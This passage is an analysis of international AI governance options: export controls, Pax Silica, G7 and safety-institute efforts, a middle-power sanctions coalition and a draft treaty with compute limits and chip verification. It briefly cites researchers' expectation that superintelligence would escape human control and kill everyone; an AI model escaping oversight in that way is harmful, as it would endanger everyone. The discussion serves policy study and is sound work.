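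The Dutch government calls this reach into its own law "unacceptable" and prefers to decide case by case (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%.

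The Dutch also argue that a wider ban would help Chinese toolmakers. An estimate by the investment firm Bernstein gives this some support: local toolmakers' share of sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. But a servicing ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers sooner than it would help the toolmakers. IO+ reports that output from existing machines would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months.

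In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law. Eastland reports one concession, under which toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X arguing that Congress should leave such bargaining to the president.

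The newsletter ChinaTalk points out that once the controls are in a statute, no president could undo them alone. It is discussing bargaining with allies, but the same limit would apply to bargaining with China. If Washington wanted to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, it would need a vote in Congress.

The equipment controls help the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI, but they contain no safety provisions. They do not require any American, Dutch or Japanese company to test a model or to use the extra time from that lead carefully.

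### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main group for AI supply chains is Pax Silica, which it launched in Washington on 12 December 2025. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) names the six governments that signed with the United States that day. Others joined over the following months:

| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
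| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| June and July 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, and the EU as a body |

Canada and Taiwan have attended without signing. France has not joined under its own name. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

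The *Pax Silica Declaration* places no legal duties on its members. They "encourage" joint projects, "seek" trusted networks and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* carries a harsher text from the time of the launch, in which the signatories want networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". That phrase is missing from the copy on the Lithuanian government's website. The milder wording probably made it easier for governments that trade heavily with China to sign.

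Some members joined in the hope of better treatment by the United States. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister, expected faster American approval of his country's investments, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts the promise of access with the Biden administration's abandoned chip rule, which would have made many countries apply for licences.

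Later statements show how the group's purpose has developed. On 25 June 2026, 35 governments, some of them outside the group, signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in which they aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". He also said that the future of AI would depend on who builds first rather than who regulates first, according to *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (Business Standard, 2026).

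In November ten members, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They called protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups would deal with AI security and resilience, which could include protecting models from theft. The declaration describes sensitive technologies only in general terms and does not require members to control them. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, but it is unclear whether they did.

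Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative as the best available group for American technology policy, but finds few tangible outcomes so far. They include a training programme with Stanford University and a system for moving AI goods quickly through Panama. Washington has committed $50 million to the Panama system, according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. Bean warns that partners will lose interest if they see no clear benefits.

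### The G7 process and the network of institutes

Two older allied efforts do concern safety. The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group. That October they published 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks companies to test models before and after release, report incidents, protect model weights and tell the public what their systems can and cannot do.

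In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, secure their models and organise internal oversight, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations had reported by that spring, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

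The scheme makes developers easier to compare and gives them some reason to avoid looking careless. But reporting is voluntary, and the OECD does not check whether the answers are true. No government has promised to act on a bad answer either, so a developer can report poor testing and remain in good standing.

Government testers have their own group. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. Its members have run joint tests:

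- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether different teams would get the same results. They found that small differences in method could change a model's score.
- In early 2025 several members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages.
- In July 2025 members published tests of AI agents, which looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

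This work matters for any agreement that depends on tests. If two institutes can get different scores from the same model, a treaty that limits dangerous capabilities also has to specify how to measure them.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then the British institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American institute had also dropped "safety". The network's new name describes its technical work fairly well, and it probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the group. No member has to test a given model, accept another member's result or stop a release.

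### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Some proposals would use an allied lead to obtain restraint from everyone else. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds up its AI quickly, and denies its adversaries chips and chipmaking machines.
2. It uses AI to gain military superiority.
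3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support.
4. Its adversaries, by then isolated, do better by accepting the same offer than by continuing to compete.

The fourth step is the hardest. Suppose Chinese leaders value catching up at 10, losing the race at 0 and the coalition's offer at 3. They should accept if they think their chance of catching up is below 30%. But once China stopped competing, the coalition could break its promise. If Chinese leaders put the chance of that at 50%, the offer is worth only 1.5 to them, and they should accept only if they think their chance of catching up is below 15%.

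Chip controls can lower China's chance of catching up, but they don't make the coalition's promises more believable. Benefits that China could keep, such as medicines or factories already built on its territory, would do that better than access to a model that Washington could switch off.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a version with more emphasis on safety. Members would regulate their own developers before asking others to accept limits. They would also share the benefits of safe AI and use their control of chips to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules.

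No government has tried either plan in full. The Biden administration's chip rule came closest, because it offered countries more chips if their data centres met American security standards. But it required little on model safety and never took full effect.

Amodei has since put more weight on caution. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that denying chips to China would give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. He also warned that democratic governments could turn AI against their own citizens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to having the evaluators.

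The 2024 plan required the coalition to move fast, but Amodei now wants developers to agree on how fast to move. He may still want the coalition to lead, since it can slow down without being overtaken if it is far ahead. His company also has a commercial interest in the chip controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Three objections

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, objected soon after Amodei's 2024 essay that a coalition racing for a lead would speed everyone up. He thinks nobody knows how to control such systems, so the winner would lose control as well. Amodei answers in his January 2026 essay that authoritarian governments would continue if democracies stopped. This is a good argument against democracies stopping alone, but it does not show that racing is better than an agreement with China.

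The evidence so far supports Tegmark's worry about how a lead would be used. In the statement on AI opportunity, the 35 signatory governments backed rules that favour growth but did not promise to use any of the lead to run tests. That could change if Congress made tests compulsory.

A second objection is that China will respond with its own bloc. After the San Francisco signing, its foreign ministry criticised "exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). But China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica cannot have prompted the proposal, though the earlier chip controls may have contributed. Smaller states can also join both groups, as Kazakhstan has.

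Retaliation against individual allies is a more immediate danger. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports of the company's chips from China, and carmakers in several countries faced shortages. A pact could reduce that danger if members promised to share supplies with any member that China punished. In San Francisco they stressed the need to coordinate against economic coercion but did not say who would supply what.

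The third objection is that allies cannot rely on American promises of access, and recent events give them good reason to doubt those promises. The statement on AI opportunity came while the US government was still blocking foreign access to Fable 5. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, and within about a day the Commerce Department issued the rule requiring a licence for every advanced chip sent there. The Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica too, and Congress is preparing to override Dutch export policy.

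Supporters can reply that governments keep joining anyway, because even uncertain access to American technology is better than none. That explains why they sign declarations, which require almost nothing, but a government that had to close a profitable export market or bind its own developers would want a firmer promise of access.

### What the allies have accepted

| Commitment | What the group has accepted | What holds members to it |
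|---|---|---|
| Keep the best chipmaking machines from China | Licence rules in the Netherlands and Japan | Their own law, and US pressure |
| Protect AI supply chains | Joint declarations and planned working groups | Political reputation |
| Disclose how developers manage risk | Voluntary company reports | The company's reputation |
| Test models together | Joint exercises between institutes | Members' interest in the results |
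| Give allies reliable access | A promise to try | Nothing beyond goodwill |
| Make developers pass tests, or limit training | Nothing as a group | |

The only binding measures in the table restrict what toolmakers may sell to China. Some members go further on their own, as the EU does with the AI Act, but the group has avoided any commitment that would require an American developer to change or delay a model.

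Much of this is because the allies depend on the United States far more than it depends on them. The group therefore tends to adopt what the US government wants, which at present is to keep its lead in AI. Declarations and joint tests also don't need a vote in Congress.

A pact on safety would therefore reach most of the leading developers, but only if the US government decided to regulate them. Its allies could not impose safety tests on the United States, but they could make that decision somewhat easier by adopting the same tests, so that American companies faced one set of rules across a large market.

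## A coalition of middle powers without the United States and China

Middle powers, such as Canada, France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, are states that have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI. They could make an agreement without waiting for either superpower. But few of them have companies that train the most capable models, so limits on their own developers would change little. To have much effect, a coalition would have to influence American and Chinese developers from abroad.

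Governments have so far tried persuasion, but some researchers want them to use trade, sanctions and, in extreme cases, force to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, launched an appeal together with other leaders. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

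1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

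Several accounts, including Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), describe a declaration on human control of AI that 22 countries adopted the same day. This is the same document, and 22 is the number of leaders who signed it. The launch announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the number as 22 leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

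The first signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed too, although all three belong to China's new AI organisation. The United Kingdom, France, Italy, Poland, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories.

The leaders did not commit their countries to anything. They created no agency and set no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They addressed their request for mandatory tests to companies, although only governments can make tests mandatory. They also chose not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). However, Støre said at the launch that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep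 control of them.

Stubb hopes the United States and China will join. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that he would prefer a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that Støre made the same comparison. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It works mainly in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their sites to open to inspection. An AI agency that followed this model would work mostly in the countries with the least AI development to inspect.

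### What followed the call

Nine more countries signed soon after the launch. Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October and agreed that experts from interested states would discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

The most practical idea came from Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reports that he suggested a pilot programme in which countries share reports of AI failures and near misses, as airlines do. He wanted reports from businesses and governments that use the models as well as from developers. This would suit a group with few developers of its own, because a bank in Singapore, for example, can report what an American model did on its network without the US government's permission.

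In November six governments and ten companies signed a separate text, the Paris Call. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong.

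The Paris Call shows that middle powers can get promises from American developers without the US government's involvement. But Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has explained how governments would enforce the promises. The French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

Britain has also moved closer to the organisers. On 12 November its AI minister and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to share methods for testing models and to look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

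Critics mostly want governments to use the powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against superintelligence, wants every country to license AI systems and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

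### A plan to make the superpowers stop

One group of researchers has designed a binding agreement meant to stop the United States and China from developing superintelligence, even if neither joined at first. Members would place their own AI work under a common inspection system and then pressure everyone outside it.

Under the plan, members would first stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The researchers cite the precedent of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-member states.

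Penalties would then rise as an outsider did more dangerous work. The order of penalties in this table comes from the plan, but the red lines are an invented example about an American company:

| What happens in the United States | What every member does |
|---|---|
| The government refuses inspections | Stops AI-related exports and restricts American AI services |
| The company lets AI systems do part of its AI research | Tightens export controls and sanctions the company and its managers |
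| AI systems do most of that research | Imposes a broad trade embargo |
| The company seems close to superintelligence | Cuts off all economic ties; a member may claim a right of self-defence |

All members would impose penalties at the same time, so outsiders would know in advance which step would lead to which penalty. Acting together is also meant to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

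None of this would take effect until members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A government could therefore sign early without paying the cost of sanctions while the group was too weak to achieve anything. The researchers expect the coalition to grow from there, because each new member makes staying outside more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

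The researchers propose such severe measures because they think that whoever fully automates AI research will have a lead that only grows, until no rival can resist. Nuclear powers, by contrast, can deter one another because each could still strike back after an attack. If the researchers are right, a country that waits until it sees the danger will act too late. If chips, electricity or slow experiments still limit the leader, or if rivals can copy its models, other countries would have more time, and the case for an embargo would be weaker.

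### Which countries could reach the threshold

The International Monetary Fund estimated in October 2025 that world GDP that year was about $117 trillion, and the UN put the world's population at about 8.2 billion. The coalition would therefore need members with a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
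|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that launched the September call | 15% | 6% | No |
| EU and India | 21.5% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six parties and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same six parties, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Japan, United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Australia and Türkiye | 20.5% | 27% | Yes |

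The EU and India are the most obvious pair, but probably among the hardest to hold together. The EU has about $21.1 trillion of GDP and 450 million people. India adds only $4.1 trillion but almost 1.5 billion people. Their combined GDP is $25.2 trillion, less than $2 trillion above the threshold. If France stayed out, they would fall below it, with under 19% of world GDP.

The group of wealthy allies has more than enough money but only about 760 million people, nearly 900 million too few. India alone could make up the shortfall. Without India, China or the United States, the group would need at least four more countries. The four most populous are Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, three of which have joined China's AI organisation.

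The EU is harder to replace, because without the EU, the United States and China, at least nine countries would have to join to reach 20% of world GDP. India is therefore pivotal for population and the EU for GDP, while a country such as Canada or Australia usually makes no difference to whether the threshold is met.

India was not among the first signatories of the September call. In 2026 it joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, so it is moving closer to the United States. But a ban on superintelligence that applied equally to the United States, China and India would avoid the unequal treatment that has kept India out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

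Another difficulty is that EU foreign policy decisions, including sanctions, require unanimity. Ordinary trade restrictions do not, and each government decides for itself on self-defence. Hungary repeatedly delayed sanctions on Russia after 2022, and one small government could similarly delay a coalition that depends on everyone acting at once.

Exchange rates also affect shares of world GDP more than they should. If European currencies fell by 15% against the dollar, the combined share of the EU and India would drop to about 19%, even if their output stayed the same. Negotiators could avoid this by fixing the shares in a named base year, as they did for the Montreal Protocol.

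A bigger weakness is that GDP and population are poor measures of leverage over AI. The EU and India could start the sanctions without Japan or South Korea, whose companies supply chipmaking machines and memory. Yet the wealthy group, which has those companies and a very valuable market for AI services, could not start them until new members raised its population. The population rule does help politically, because Washington could not easily dismiss a coalition with a fifth of humanity as a club of rich countries.

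### Pressure on individual members

Instead of confronting the whole coalition, Washington could threaten the most exposed member and offer it an exemption if it left. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods there, which was only about 3% of its GDP.

The proposal is for members to act together so that none of them stands out. This helps before sanctions begin, because nobody has to go first, but it helps less afterwards, because the retaliating government decides where the harm falls. Suppose the United States can inflict 10 points of harm on a coalition of ten. If it spreads the harm evenly, each member loses 1 point and may accept that. If it puts all 10 points on one member, that member will probably leave. The other nine could prevent this by compensating it with 1 point each, so that every member again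 loses 1.

Members would have to agree on such payments in advance and trust one another to make them. Lithuania's experience is discouraging. After it let Taiwan open an office in its capital in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization but later dropped it.

Members also depend on American models and protection. Until 11 October 2026, the US government blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports. If a coalition's experts lost such access, they might not know when a company had crossed a red line.

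An embargo would put defence at risk too. Germany, Japan and South Korea all host American troops, and most European members rely on the United States through NATO. None of them depends on China for defence, so governments would find it much easier to punish a Chinese company than an American one. If they punished only Chinese companies, they would help the United States win the AI race.

The researchers reply that dependence is already dangerous. They call the alternative, siding with a superpower, the "Vassal's Wager." A middle power that does this has to hope that the winner will keep control of its AI and respect the middle power's independence, and it has little influence over either outcome.

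The case for joining depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. Suppose it considers superintelligence 20 times as bad as a confrontation with Washington. Joining is then worthwhile only if its membership makes superintelligence at least 5 percentage points less likely. India might believe its membership would do that, because the coalition may not start without it. Denmark is very unlikely to believe the same about itself and would do better to let the others take the risk, unless the trade restrictions on outsiders would hurt it more than membership. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away would probably not join in either case.

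### If a superpower expects to win

Sanctions also work only if the target expects to lose more from them than it expects to gain by continuing. Suppose a government values a decisive lead in AI at 100 and expects to lose 10 from economic isolation. It will stop only if it thinks its chance of getting that lead is below 10%. If automated research raises that chance to 30%, the expected loss from isolation would have to be more than 30 to make it stop.

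The researchers accept that even complete isolation may not be enough once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, so they want the coalition to form early. But governments are least likely to accept an embargo early, when the danger is hard to see. The period when governments are frightened enough to act and sanctions could still work may be short, or may never come.

A coalition that only just met the threshold would also be small for the task. The United States and China together have about 43% of world GDP, about twice the combined share of the EU and India. Russia, with a far smaller economy than either superpower, has continued its war in Ukraine through years of Western sanctions. The plan would become more realistic if the coalition grew as the researchers hope. If China joined the EU and India, the three would have 38% of world GDP, against 26% for the United States.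 But Chinese leaders would then have to let inspectors see China's AI work, and Americans would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them.

The remaining claim, self-defence, is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act before an attack, but only when the attack is imminent and nothing else can stop it. A training run is not an attack, and members cannot change the rights of outsiders by agreeing among themselves to treat it as one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

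The military problem is more serious than the legal one. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on either country's data centres could start the kind of war that the coalition wants to avoid. Neither government is likely to believe a threat of such an attack, so the threat probably adds little to the pressure from sanctions. It could also keep cautious governments from signing.

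### Bargaining with Washington

The research organisation Forethought has described a strategy in which middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to AI and safeguards. They could tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, provide sites and electricity for data centres, or invest.

A US government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to listen to such an offer, but it would treat an embargo as hostile. The agreement could also start with two or three countries. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, have more to offer than their share of world GDP suggests, and they would not need India to join.

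Once the United States was far ahead, it would need its partners less and could withdraw their access, as it briefly did in June 2026. Partners should therefore prefer to offer help that they can stop. Servicing machines is better for this than a single large investment, because the US government would have to honor the bargain to keep receiving the service. For the same reason, partners should seek safeguards early. A partner could ask to place its own testers in American companies before it tightened its export rules.

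This strategy would not reassure China, and it might speed up the race by helping one side. A government that mainly fears American or Chinese domination may accept these drawbacks, but one that fears superintelligence no matter who builds it has much less reason to.

### Pooling capacity

Brookings argues that middle powers should pool their resources to gain more computing power and expertise of their own. Few could afford this separately. Britain and Norway have taken a small step in that direction, since their November statement also covers computing infrastructure and new AI hardware.

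The EU is further along, but its seven planned AI computing centres would cost about a twentieth of what five American companies were expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Von der Leyen says Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for what she calls tech sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. EU leaders are due to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

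A pool on this scale would not catch up with the leading American developers, and its chips would still mostly come from Nvidia, but it could still be useful. If hospitals and public offices could switch to a somewhat weaker European or Canadian model within days, a sudden American order would do less damage. Shared computing power would also let governments run their own tests on open-weight models and check some of what developers tell them.

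Pooling computing capacity would make any coalition harder to intimidate. It would conflict with the plan to stop superintelligence only if members used the new computing centres to join the race to build it. Members could agree from the start to limit the size of training runs there, and they would give up little by doing so, since they could not afford the largest runs anyway.

### Using the market instead of an embargo

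Members could each pass a law requiring independent tests before a company sells an advanced model in their market, and accept one another's results. This would go further than an appeal but not as far as an embargo, and it follows from what the leaders asked for in September. The EU already has much of the necessary law.

The six wealthy parties that fail the population test would be well suited to this. Companies would have to pass the tests to sell in these markets, which make up 30% of world GDP, and passing would give them access to all six. The parties would not need a treaty at first, and none would have to stop trading with the United States. Washington might still retaliate, as it has threatened to do over Europe's digital rules, but the product rule would also apply to Chinese and European companies.

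Such laws would reach American and Chinese developers only when they wanted to sell abroad. A company could still train a more capable model and use it for its own research without offering it to foreign customers. The researchers worry most about this case, which a sales rule could not prevent.

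## A treaty led by the United States and China to stop superintelligence

The United States and China could also agree to stop developing superintelligence, and then bring in other countries. Neither government has proposed this, but researchers at MIRI, the institute that rejects the Non-Proliferation Treaty as too weak a model for AI, have drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. MIRI published a shorter account, *Summary*, in May 2026.

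The researchers expect that superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and probably kill everyone. They argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping, since nuclear regulators act on far smaller risks. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant or easy to control will find the terms they propose excessive.

### The council and the limits on training

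The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other states. The council would appoint a director-general to run a technical body that tracks chips, checks training runs and classifies research. In an emergency the director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

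| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

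The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, so a hospital or a programmer would notice little at first, but developers could not build larger successors. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

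The parties would also ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers spread training across hidden sites, or improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as finding new drugs, could continue.

One precedent for a ban on publishing AI research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. American courts have never settled whether that rule violates the right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would almost certainly be challenged on the same grounds.

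### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

The treaty would limit research because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit, and repeats the exercise every year with the latest methods:

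| Years after the limit starts | What the legal run is worth, in compute at today's efficiency | Compute needed to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

By the second year, the largest legal training run would achieve more than the one that produced gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025 that took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After a little over four years, a developer could match the smallest run banned today with 10²² FLOP, without having to report it. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that much computing in about a week.

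The estimate is an average of past progress. Gains may be smaller for small training runs, since some methods only help at a large scale. Gains can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

The technical body could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually have to inspect home computers. The alternative is to slow the research. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the same hundredfold gain would take more than 17 years. How long the treaty lasts therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is also the hardest part to verify.

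### Finding the chips that already exist

Verification starts with chips because they are easier to count than software. The draft covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Main ways to find it | Under monitoring by |
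|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Satellites, electricity use, sales records | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, interviews | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Purchase schemes, inspections, undercover police work | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | The same methods, less reliably | Year 2 |

These dates roughly match the time each owner would need to finish a banned run, so a cluster hidden on the first day would come under monitoring at about the time it could finish one. However, the treaty text gives states 120 days to gather every covered cluster, while the schedule in its appendix allows two years for the smallest, so negotiators would have to choose one of the two deadlines.

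Governments could start locating large data centres now, without a treaty, because a site with 10,000 H100s is hard to hide from a satellite. Smuggled chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed 1% of the lower figure, those 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 12 days. But the same chips would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a low limit leaves some room for mistakes.

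### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. This looks feasible soon, because two or three of TSMC's plants probably make most AI chips. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no state could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

Parties could normally buy chips from one another. Each sale of a chipmaking machine would need the council's consent, since a machine lets a country produce chips for years.

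Taiwan could take part without signing. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's chip factories. China's own chip factories may be a bigger obstacle, because Beijing is building them to escape foreign control and would have to open them to foreign inspectors.

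### Telling training from ordinary use

Data centres can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer users' questions. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow ordinary use but make large-scale training impractical. They could also measure power use and network traffic.

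Inspectors can also have the operator declare what its chips did, then rerun randomly chosen hours to see whether the results match. If an operator secretly uses 1% of its hours for training, inspectors who rerun 100 hours have a 63% chance of picking at least one that was falsely declared. Rerunning 300 hours raises the chance to 95%.

All this requires people on site. Monitoring chips securely from a distance needs new technology, which Scher and colleagues estimate would take two to five years to develop before it could withstand a government trying to cheat. Installing it would then take more time. The draft requires owners to switch off their chips until inspectors can verify what the chips are doing.

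Training and use are also becoming harder to tell apart. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing what works, and much of this looks like ordinary use. Slow cables would hinder it less than they hinder older kinds of training.

### Watching the researchers

American and Chinese officials could not detect new ideas by counting chips, so to check the research ban they would interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading AI companies have few enough technical staff to make this manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that they employ about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

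A researcher's own government could have someone in the room during the interview, so a Chinese scientist might not say much to an American inspector. The promises to whistleblowers may be more useful. Parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and confidentiality contracts could not stop whistleblowers from reporting violations.

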